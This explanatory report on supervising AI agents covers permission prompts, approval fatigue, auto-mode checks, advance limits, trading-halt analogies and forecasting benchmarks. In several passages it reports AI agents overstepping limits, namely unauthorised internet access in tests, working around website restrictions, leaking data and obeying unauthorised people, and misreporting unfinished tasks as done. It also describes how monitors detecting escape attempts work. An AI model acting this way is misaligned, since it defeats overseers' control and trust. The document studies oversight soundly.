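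Frequent prompts can also lead to approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. Anthropic thinks the high approval rate suggests that many people click without reading, but the rate is weak evidence by itself because most commands are harmless. If one command in 100 were dangerous, a reviewer who never made a mistake would approve 99% of them. Frequent approval also doesn't show that people trust the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that it may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to finish the work.

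Wu and colleagues asked developers how they checked both an agent's code and its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Careful code review doesn't make up for approving actions this way, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

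General awareness of the risks didn't seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. These figures are based on developers' own accounts of their habits.

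### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic tested people's attention directly before changing how Claude Code asks for permission. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on several subscription plans have started in auto mode, which replaces most permission prompts with a check by another AI model.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the original design. The agent may read files and edit those inside the project without a check. For most other actions, a fast filter flags anything that looks risky, and a slower process then examines it. The check uses the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might make a bad command look reasonable.

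The check is meant to block harmful actions that the user has not authorised. For example, a user asks an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code, and the agent tries to delete branches from a shared server. The check should block the command because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. It might protect the developer's folder in the same way, without any information about its contents.

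For the experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. Anthropic also put the same commands through auto mode.

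| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89%. Together they would have caught 943, only six more than auto mode alone. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. So combining the two would have brought little of the benefit seen in medical diagnosis.

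The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. This supports the idea of approval fatigue, although Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue can't be the main reason for the poor result, because the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even near the start.

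The setting may explain some of those misses. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no files of their own to lose and may have assumed that nothing could go wrong. A developer has more reason to read a command that would change a company's live database. The testers also had little chance to use contextual judgement, since they didn't know the project as its owner would and the danger was visible in the command itself. The experiment therefore measures whether people notice an obvious danger, but not whether they have relevant information that the machine lacks.

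Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode blocked in this experiment, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. But in an earlier test on 10,000 real actions from its staff's sessions, auto mode blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones.

People did much better in another experiment. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports that participants who approved actions step by step rejected about 60% of those that went beyond the agent's task. Each participant faced seven such actions, whereas Anthropic's testers faced one dangerous command, and people may look harder when they keep finding problems. Dangerous commands are rare in real sessions, so Anthropic's experiment is probably more realistic in this respect.

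Auto mode's weak point is judging what the user wanted. When Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, it let 17% through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. A request to clean up a proposed code change, for example, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the record of earlier changes. Users know what they meant, so they could catch some of these mistakes by reading the command. Some of the 52 actions were collected because an employee had refused them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

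### Flagged sessions and rejected plans

Anthropic also compared the two methods in real work, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. All the sessions came from accounts whose owners had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model graded the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. The model also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

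Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least severity level 7 that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval did worse at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Unlike the experiment, these sessions involved people's own projects. But the users chose their own settings, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety system flagged. The comparison is consistent with the experiment, but it can't show how much of the difference auto mode caused. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result.

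Users seem to pay more attention to Claude Code's plans than to its single permission requests, rejecting 39% of plans but only 3% of requests. A plan describes the intended work in ordinary language, so users can compare it with what they want without interpreting each command.

A rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous, though. The user may prefer a different design or think of another requirement while reading. Most single commands deserve approval, so their low rejection rate is partly justified. The difference in rejection rates is good evidence that people engage with plans, but it doesn't show that they detect 13 times as many dangers in them.

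### Do experienced users foresee trouble better?

Usage data seem more favourable to human foresight. In Anthropic's February 2026 analysis, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% among people with around ten sessions. Anthropic suggests that experienced users have switched from approving each action to active monitoring, and may have better instincts about when to step in.

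The switch to automatic approval could itself produce more interruptions, because people who no longer approve each command can't refuse a bad one at the prompt and have to interrupt instead. Suppose people's habits under each method stay the same, both kinds of session have the same number of turns, and the share of sessions on automatic approval rises from 20% to 40%. For interruptions to rise from 5% to 9% of turns, people would have to interrupt 21% of turns under automatic approval and 1% under manual approval. A gap that large is possible but seems unlikely, so the switch probably explains only part of the rise.

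Better foresight is only one possible explanation for the rest. As Anthropic acknowledges, experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. They may also have differed from lighter users from the start. The analysis covered only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily are probably more skilled or demanding than those who try it ten times.

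The reasons for interrupting are mixed too. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself classified, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32%. In 17%, they interrupted because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. In 7%, they already had enough help to continue alone, and in 5% they had changed their requirements. The first group includes interruptions that involve contextual judgement and perhaps some foresight, but the others mostly do not.

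To test whether users foresee mistakes, researchers would need to know whether each interruption came before a mistake took effect and whether the agent would otherwise have made that mistake. Anthropic's figures don't include either piece of information, so researchers can't use them to tell whether a user has become better at spotting trouble or less patient.

Other evidence suggests that most correction happens after the agent has acted. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted Claude Code in about 4.5% of turns, but objected to or corrected its work after about 46%. The median turn lasts 20 seconds, so waiting for the agent to finish usually takes little time. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports, based on Anthropic's data, that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted.

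People who delegate more don't seem to watch the risky moments more closely. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who gave agents more freedom tended to approve more actions without close review when an approval prompt appeared.

There are some signs that users can anticipate an agent's mistakes. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes users who stopped an agent before it could make a mistake, especially one they couldn't undo. They did this particularly in tasks they had already repeated because of earlier errors. These users had seen how the agent failed and could recognise when it was about to fail in the same way again.

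### Errors that pass the tests

If experience with agents improved people's judgement in general, it should also help them find mistakes in finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers each use an agent for six short tasks. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks and code that failed the automated tests in two more. In the other two, the code had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the tests but broke one of the task's requirements. The researchers warned everyone in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

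The programmers fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't, they still rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These results fit the finding that knowledge of the subject helps people direct an agent, and count against the idea that using agents a lot is enough to make someone a better supervisor.

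A visible failure made people more careful, but a single success may be enough to make them relax again. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came straight after one with failed tests, but only 1 of 11 when they had a correct result in between. These numbers are small.

Dissanayake and colleagues tested people on code that the agent had already finished, so the results don't show how early someone would notice a mistake while watching the agent work. Even with no time limit, participants left most of the silent defects in the code they handed over, so extra time is not always enough.

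### Displays and pauses

Better displays might help people notice more. In interviews for *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 12 experienced users of coding agents wanted to see more than the final result, but often struggled to tell from the agent's log why something had failed.

A log can also mislead. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 people supervise an agent that used a web browser. One participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, but the order contained only two. On the hardest task, comparing the prices of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer.

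The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant steps. They tested it on 12 other people, who judged whether an agent's finished answers were correct.

| Result | Ordinary log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people correctly rejected an answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

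The new display saved time, but it hardly improved accuracy and made people more confident in their mistakes. Green ticks beside the requirements may have reassured them, even when the agent had wrongly marked a requirement as met. In an earlier test, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's approach was reasonable. A supervisor can therefore understand the agent's plan and still miss a step that the agent carried out badly.

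Pausing the agent at well-chosen moments looks more promising. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes a model that decides when an agent should stop for a person to check its work, to minimize the task's total time. In a test with 48 people, these pauses cut completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them.

A simplified calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose a check takes *c* seconds, each step takes *s* seconds, and the agent makes a mistake at any given step with a small probability *p*. If the person checks every *k* steps, a mistake wastes about half of those steps on average, so the cost per step is roughly

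c ÷ k + p × s × k ÷ 2

which is lowest when

k = √(2c ÷ (p × s)).

If a check takes 30 seconds and each step takes 10 seconds with a 2% chance of a mistake, the person should check about every 17 steps, or roughly every three minutes. If the agent runs ten times faster, the best interval becomes about 55 steps, which take less than a minute. The person then checks more often, but the agent can take more steps between checks because it redoes lost work quickly, so its speed is an advantage for mistakes of this kind.

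Regular checks may also become tedious. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing an AI learning assistant's conversations with students. The tutors found the work repetitive. A filter that let them choose which conversations to read made it more interesting, but they remained unsure whether their corrections had any effect. Without feedback on their corrections, reviewers also have little chance to learn which early signs matter.

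The calculation depends on the person noticing every mistake at the next check and on the agent being able to redo the work. Many of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants would have missed some mistakes. The deletion of the customer's records may also leave the agent nothing to restore by the next check.

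## Setting limits before an AI agent acts

The developer could have protected the customer's records without watching the agent. Before starting it, the developer could have denied it permission to delete files, or told it to list the folders it would delete and wait for approval. Either precaution takes a minute and works equally well however fast the agent runs.

Managers have long supervised people this way. In 1954 the management writer Peter Drucker described a model in which a manager gives a subordinate goals and limits beforehand and judges the results afterwards, without intervening while the work is done. Baum and colleagues draw on this model but point out that it relies on shared understanding. A secretary has learned over the years what matters in the job, and the employer can check in conversation whether the secretary sees why a request is important. An AI agent may lack that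 background, and talking to it may not reliably correct a misunderstanding. The employer therefore has to write down much of what a secretary would already know.

### Specification, action and inspection

Baum and colleagues divide anticipatory oversight into three phases, which they illustrate with the research-group leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. In the specification phase, she writes down what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, what it should consider when no rule settles a case, and when it must ask her. They don't write out these instructions in full, but hers might look like this:

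| Part | Sample instructions |
|---|---|
| Aims | Answer routine messages within a working day. Give my students' requests priority over press requests. |
| Limits | Never send unpublished work to anyone outside the group. Never agree to a payment or a contract. Never permanently delete a message. |
| Considerations | Students often write at short notice because they are stuck. A late request may still be important. |
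| Escalation conditions | Ask me before you decline a student for the second time in a month, before you turn down a journalist who is also a collaborator, and whenever two of these instructions conflict. |

She can take some of this from her existing duties. Her job obliges her to supervise students, and her university has rules on confidentiality. But her duties can conflict, for example when a student needs urgent help on the day a funder expects a report. She can decide in advance which comes first or have the agent ask her.

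The condition about declining a student twice addresses a harm that is hard to see in any single message. In the example, the agent has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a slot that is already taken. But students tend to ask late, so over a week most of the refusals go to them. The agent might also forward an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people, each with a plausible reason to see it, spreading confidential work far more widely than she would accept. A condition that counts refusals or forwards can catch these patterns early.

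Each condition also takes up her time. If the agent handles forty messages an hour and her conditions cover 5% of them, she gets two questions an hour and can think about each. If they cover half, she gets twenty and is close to approving every message again.

In the action phase, the agent works within these limits, which can take effect in several ways. Training can incline the agent to keep unpublished work confidential. The agent's software can check each message before it goes out. The mail system can block any attachment from the manuscripts folder, whatever the agent decides. Baum and colleagues regard these methods as complementary, but only the checks and blocks still protect her when the agent misjudges a case.

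In the inspection phase, she compares what the agent did with her instructions, perhaps briefly every evening and more thoroughly once a month. She may not realize how much she minds students being turned away until she sees a week of refusals. The students may also raise objections that hadn't occurred to her. She then revises the instructions, so she can start with incomplete foresight and improve it, provided the early mistakes are tolerable.

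### Four points of failure

Baum and colleagues identify four points where this process can fail. One is a specification failure, in which the instructions leave out something the person's role requires. If the research-group leader never mentions her students, the agent can follow her instructions perfectly and still turn them away.

A translation failure occurs when the instructions are sound but the system doesn't turn them into working limits. She may write that manuscripts are confidential unless a co-author needs one, but the software only lets her block particular addresses. A similar failure happened on a larger scale in 2026, when some of Anthropic's most powerful models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing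 partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, so the limit people were relying on did not exist.

In a compliance failure, the limit is in place but the agent doesn't keep to it. For example, the agent might obey the ban on sending manuscripts as attachments but paste the text into a reply. Baum and colleagues consider this the failure most clearly documented in research on deployed agents. They cite tests by Shapira and colleagues in which agents disclosed sensitive information and obeyed people who had no authority over them.

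The same tests show how inspection can fail, because some agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished. A supervisor who read only the agent's report would have missed this. The records may also be too long to read. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for models that had reached the open internet. Reading that many transcripts at one a second would take a person 15 years. At this scale, people have to rely on software to select what they read, and they may never see what it misses.

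Baum and colleagues hold the person who delegated the work answerable for two of the four failures, poor instructions and careless inspection, and the system's provider answerable for the other two, failures of translation and compliance. They argue that even if everyone did their part, the person who delegated still has to explain any harm, though they are not necessarily to blame, because they had the chance to take precautions. Assigning responsibility this way does not prevent harm such as a leaked manuscript.

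### Does this give only an illusion of control?

Written limits, logs and records of revisions can make a system look well controlled when nobody is controlling it. A company could approve a long list of rules, hold monthly reviews that change nothing, and show the paperwork to a regulator. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

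Baum and colleagues accept that their approach carries this risk but reply that it makes an illusion easier to recognise. Instructions that give reasons are visibly different from a checklist written for a regulator, and reading an agent's actions for patterns is different from merely storing them. The person in charge also remains answerable for harm even after completing all the paperwork.

This reply only partly succeeds, because someone has to look for these differences, and a company that neglects inspection is unlikely to notice the neglect. Being answerable gives the research-group leader a reason to set good limits but doesn't tell her whether they work. Baum and colleagues offer a better test elsewhere in their paper. They require that the agent's behaviour change when its instructions change, and they suggest trying draft instructions on simulated cases. She could send a test copy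 of the agent a fake request for a manuscript, once with the limit in place and once without it. If the agent does the same thing both times, the limit had no effect.

Such a test can expose a useless limit, but it can't show that a limit will hold in situations nobody tried. Baum and colleagues think today's agents probably don't meet their conditions, and conclude that high-risk uses should wait until agents do. Their account is philosophical and doesn't measure how much harm advance limits prevent.

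### Editing an agent's plan

The developer could also read the agent's plan and correct it before the work begins. Users of Claude Code seem to take plans seriously, since they reject 39% of them, but rejecting a plan is easier than improving it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people could improve an agent's plans. In a simulation, 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks. About half could edit the plan before it ran. Independently of this, about half could check and correct each action as the agent carried it out.

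The researchers graded each plan from 1 to 5. The agent's original plans were flawed for the first three tasks and perfect for the others. Where the two groups of editors had different averages, the table shows both.

| Task | Agent's plan | Average after people could edit it |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3 and 2.4 |
| Repay a credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Book a television repair | 3.0 | 2.7 and 2.9 |
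| Set and change alarms | 5.0 | 4.3 and 4.8 |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6 and 4.8 |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.7 and 4.6 |

Editing clearly helped only with the currency exchange. The agent had put two transactions into one step, but the software could carry out only one action per step, so it skipped the other. Nobody got the right result without editing the plan, and only 10% to 13% did with editing.

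People made a good plan worse in the alarm task. The agent set the alarms correctly in 89% to 95% of cases when it used its own plan, but in only 75% to 82% when people could edit the plan. Across all tasks, people deleted steps 394 times and added steps 183 times, so some may have removed details that the agent needed.

People also had trouble telling which plans needed editing. Among those who couldn't edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each of the three flawed plans to produce a correct result. Like the bail judges who overrode good recommendations, many editors seem to have made changes without a good reason to think the machine was wrong.

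Reviewing a plan can't prevent mistakes the agent makes while carrying it out. For the trip to Japan, the plan was perfect, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Only 3% to 6% of trips came out right when the agent worked alone, compared with 22% to 23% when people could correct its actions.

The experiment was a hard test for the editors because they had to learn an unfamiliar format, and the researchers marked plans down for breaking its rules. The tasks were also imaginary, so the editors couldn't use knowledge of their own money or travel that the agent lacked. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models. A better model would leave fewer flaws to correct, but it would also produce more good plans that editors could make worse. The results are a reason to be careful about rewriting an agent's steps. They are less informative about adding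 a limit, such as telling the agent not to touch a certain folder, because a limit draws on what the developer knows and leaves the steps to the agent.

### Limits on electronic trading

Stock markets have used advance limits on machine-speed activity for years. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated traders reacting to one another amplified a sudden fall in US share prices. Regulators responded with price bands, which US exchanges began to use in 2013. For most of the day, computers block any trade in the shares of most large companies at a price more than 5% above or below the average of the previous five minutes.

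If the average is $100, for example, nobody can trade at less than $95 or more than $105. Suppose the price falls to $95 and sellers are offering more shares than buyers want. If the offers at $95 are still there after 15 seconds, the exchange pauses trading in that share for five minutes.

Price bands combine a fast automatic stop with slow human judgement. The computer can pause trading before anyone knows whether the price fell because of bad news or a software fault, and traders then have five minutes to find out. An unnecessary pause does little harm.

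A trading firm also needs limits of its own, as the brokerage Knight Capital discovered on 1 August 2012. The US markets regulator, the SEC, describes what happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight had installed new code for sending orders to the market, but a technician had missed one of its eight servers. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and some of the new orders activated it. Because of an untested change made in 2005, the function no longer stopped when it had bought or sold enough shares.

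Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million, or about $10 million for every minute of the fault.

The SEC found that Knight had no adequate check comparing the orders leaving the system with those entering it, and no procedure for halting the system when it behaved abnormally. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the orders when the account exceeded it. By the end, Knight had unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. At the average rate, the account would have passed $2 million in about a second, so an automatic stop at that limit could have prevented nearly all of the loss.

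Knight relied on people to notice the problem instead. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but their monitoring screen didn't show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. An internal system had also sent staff 97 emails, starting at about 8:01 a.m., that named an error in the old function. Anyone who understood them would have had almost an hour and a half to respond before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts and nobody acted on them.

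The fault came from a server that had never received the new code. The staff misdiagnosed it and made matters worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function on those servers too. Removing recently installed code is a natural response to a sudden fault. But the staff could have disconnected the system without understanding the cause, and the SEC concluded that they had needed clear guidance on when to do so.

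Knight had also drawn too narrow a lesson from an earlier mistake. In 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the real market. Knight fixed that system but didn't ask whether it could stop bad orders from other causes. Inspection is much less useful if each review only prevents the same mistake from happening again.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under a 2010 rule that requires such controls.

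Price bands would not have fully replaced Knight's own limits. In 75 of the 154 stocks Knight traded that morning, its trades made up over a fifth of the trading and contributed to price moves of more than 5%. In many of the others, it could have kept accumulating unwanted shares without moving the price far enough to trigger a pause. Even a large move can stay within the bands if it is gradual, because the average price used to set them moves too.

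### Actions that nobody listed

People who set trading limits know what the machine can do: it sends orders to buy or sell, each with a price and a quantity. According to *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026), a deeper difference is that a trading system carries out a strategy that analysts have specified in advance and can test before using it, whereas a general-purpose agent works out what to do after it receives a goal and may combine its tools in ways that nobody foresaw.

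Gardhouse and colleagues describe a harmless example. Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine, with instructions to stock it, set prices and make a profit. When the same system later ran one at the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Hardly anyone would think to forbid a vending machine's manager from buying fish, but a spending cap would have limited the loss even if nobody had foreseen the purchase.

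Limits can apply to an agent's particular actions or to its effects, such as how much money it spends or which files leave the company. But some effects are hard to define, and an agent may not comply with the limit. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping.

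Most of these were what Baum and colleagues call compliance failures. People had foreseen, at least in general terms, that the agent should not go further, and had restricted it. The agent should have stopped to ask, but it treated the restriction as an obstacle to its task. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but these cases are a warning against relying on an agent to obey every limit it meets.

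Foster recommends enforcing important limits outside the agent, in a smaller and simpler system that people can check more thoroughly. They then have to prove only that the mail system blocks a manuscript, not that the agent will never decide to send one. Anthropic took this approach after the incidents by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension works whatever the model decides, but it also rules out any test that needs the live web.

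Anthropic has also built an automatic check that is closer to a trading pause. As described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it looks for models trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. When it detects an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Because the action is already blocked, the person can take time to work out what happened. Unlike a price band, the check has to interpret what the model is doing, so it can miss an attempt or stop harmless work.

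An agent that reads email or web pages also has to distinguish its supervisor's instructions from everyone else's. Foster points out that an agent interprets both in the same way, so a stranger's message may influence it as a command would. The research-group leader should therefore keep her limits where no incoming message can change them.

### Actions that can and cannot be undone

Limits set in advance can be looser where mistakes are easy to undo. Foster argues that an unsure agent should prefer reversible actions and require stronger justification for irreversible ones. If asking a question counts as the intervention, the earlier rule for acting under uncertainty shows how much difference reversibility can make.

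Suppose the research-group leader needs one minute to answer a question from the agent. If the agent puts a message in the wrong folder, she needs two minutes to find and move it, so a question is worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake is above 50%. If it sends a manuscript to a rival, she might lose the equivalent of 200 hours' work, or 12,000 minutes, so a question is worthwhile if the chance of a mistake is above one in 12,000. She can let the agent file messages freely and check a sample later, but she should require it to ask before it sends any manuscript.

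Whether she can undo an action also depends on when she notices it. A deleted file is recoverable only as long as a backup exists. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (Fortune, October 2026) describes a case in which Claude submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police had marked it as spam, but about two months passed before Anthropic detected and reported the mistake. If officers had acted on the tip, withdrawing it could not have recovered the time they spent.

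Small reversible actions can also add up to an irreversible harm. The research-group leader can rebook any one of the meetings her agent declined, but a student who has gone without supervision until the thesis deadline can't get those weeks back. The leader therefore needs to limit how many meetings the agent can decline.

The best precaution is often to make an action reversible. A mail system can hold each message for ten minutes before sending it, and a company can have its agent move unwanted folders to a holding area for 30 days instead of deleting them. The holding area would protect the customer's records even if the developer had forgotten about them, as long as somebody noticed they were gone within the 30 days and the agent had no other way to delete them. The developer would only have to foresee that the agent might delete something important, without knowing which folder.

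## Whether people can foresee the behaviour of more capable AI

Even the 30-day holding area depends on the developer expecting bad deletions. A more capable agent should make fewer of these mistakes, but the developer may find the remaining ones harder to foresee.

The case for a lasting human advantage has three premises: people can predict where an AI will go wrong, they know relevant things that it doesn't, and they can act before the harm happens. Often all three have to hold. Without a holding area, the developer has to expect the agent to delete folders that nobody opens, know what this one contains, and block the deletion in time. If each premise held in 80% of cases, independently of the others, all three would hold in about half.

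### Predicting where an AI will fail

People judge what an AI can do from what they have seen it do, much as a manager decides which jobs to give a new colleague. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of people who saw what a language model had got right or wrong and then judged where else it would succeed. Their judgements followed consistent patterns, but the models' abilities did not match those patterns. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it.

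GPT-4 is long out of date, but the likely explanation applies to newer models too. People usually learn skills in a familiar order, so a programmer who can fix an obscure timing fault can almost certainly rename a variable. Suppose a developer correctly puts a new colleague's chance of getting a simple job wrong at 10%, and at 1% after seeing them do a hard one. For an AI whose abilities come in a different order, the same success might lower the chance only to 8%. A developer who treats the AI like a colleague stops checking simple jobs that fail eight times as often as expected. Expertise may not help, because experts learn what is hard by doing the work and watching other people do it.

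Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that the models they tested failed more often on questions that people found harder, but were not reliable even on the easiest ones.

More mistakes can therefore go uncaught with a more capable AI, even if it makes fewer overall. Suppose, as an invented example, that a weak agent makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 tasks and the developer expects and catches 80, so 20 get through. A stronger agent makes only 40 in the same tasks, but the developer expects and catches just 10, so 30 get through. A large enough improvement in the agent would outweigh this effect.

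Later research is mixed on how well people predict AI's failures. The most favourable result comes from *SciPredict* (2026), which asked language models and human experts to predict the outcomes of natural science experiments. The experts also rated the difficulty and feasibility of each prediction. Models were more accurate on the questions that experts rated as easier and more feasible, while the models' own confidence was no guide to their accuracy. So experts could tell roughly which answers to trust. But some of this difficulty probably lies in the questions themselves. If an experiment could easily go either way, people and AI will both struggle to predict it, and an expert can see that without knowing anything about AI.

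*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) tested how well models estimate probabilities without any examples to learn from. Their accuracy varied widely even between tasks based on the same dataset, and strength in particular subjects didn't explain the variation. For example, a model given someone's survey answers might be good at predicting whether they have a job but bad at predicting whether they have moved house. A supervisor who tests a model on a few questions from their own field therefore can't assume it will do as well on the next one.

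The length of a task may also help people predict whether AI will succeed at it. *BRIDGE* (2026) found that models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and that the best models released in 2025 succeeded half the time on tasks of roughly one to two and a half hours. But *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), which uses thousands of workers' evaluations of AI on text-based tasks from their jobs, found that success falls much more gradually as tasks get longer. The estimated success rate was 67% for tasks near the short end of the range, 57% for mid-length tasks and 44% for tasks near the long end.

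With a slope like that, knowing a task's length does little to help a supervisor choose which tasks to check. The AI would fail at 33 of 100 very short tasks and 56 of 100 very long ones. A supervisor who checked only the long ones would find 63% of the failures, compared with 50% for one who checked 100 of the 200 tasks at random. Most real tasks differ less in length than these, so the advantage would usually be smaller.

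The failures of the newest models may also be harder to put into words. Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 still falls well short of people in parts of many tasks, but no longer because of simple errors or invented facts. This is one experienced user's impression, but there is a reason to expect it. Developers can train away the failures that people notice and describe, so the remaining ones will tend to be hard to notice or describe. A model's behaviour in use is also harder to predict when the model can detect that it is being tested.

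Supervisors can learn the habits of a particular AI instead of reasoning from what people find hard. Some users of web agents did this when they stopped an agent just before it repeated an earlier mistake. But an AI's habits can change with each new version. Researchers would need to follow the same supervisors through several versions to find out how much of their knowledge carries over.

### AI and human forecasters

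Predicting an AI's mistakes gives people an advantage only if they do it before that AI, or another one watching it, does. Forecasting tournaments show how well AI now predicts events in general. The benchmark is superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses two kinds of question. A computer generates dataset questions from series such as share prices. Market questions come from prediction platforms, where many people have already estimated the chance of an event. Earlier in 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters had a clear lead on market questions, with a Brier score of about 0.039 against 0.059 for the best AI. The Brier score is the average of

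(forecast probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Taking square roots, the superforecasters' probabilities were typically about 20 percentage points from the outcome and the AI's about 24. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the comparison.

That lead had disappeared by July. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in overall accuracy. On market questions, a system from Cassi AI ranked slightly above the superforecasters' median forecast. But the superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time.

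The market questions also come with a price, which is the platform's estimate of the probability. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had clearly beaten that price, after allowing for the number tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. An AI can therefore score well on these questions by staying close to an estimate that a crowd has already made, but a supervisor watching an agent has no such estimate.

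Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids part of this problem by hiding its professional forecasters' predictions from the AI systems, or bots, that compete with them. It compares a team of professionals with a team of the best bots. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores so far.

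| Tournament | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in both 2026 tournaments was small enough to be due to chance. In the spring, according to Metaculus, they did better than the bots on 64% of the 99 questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin. Nine of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot in the spring, but only four did in the summer.

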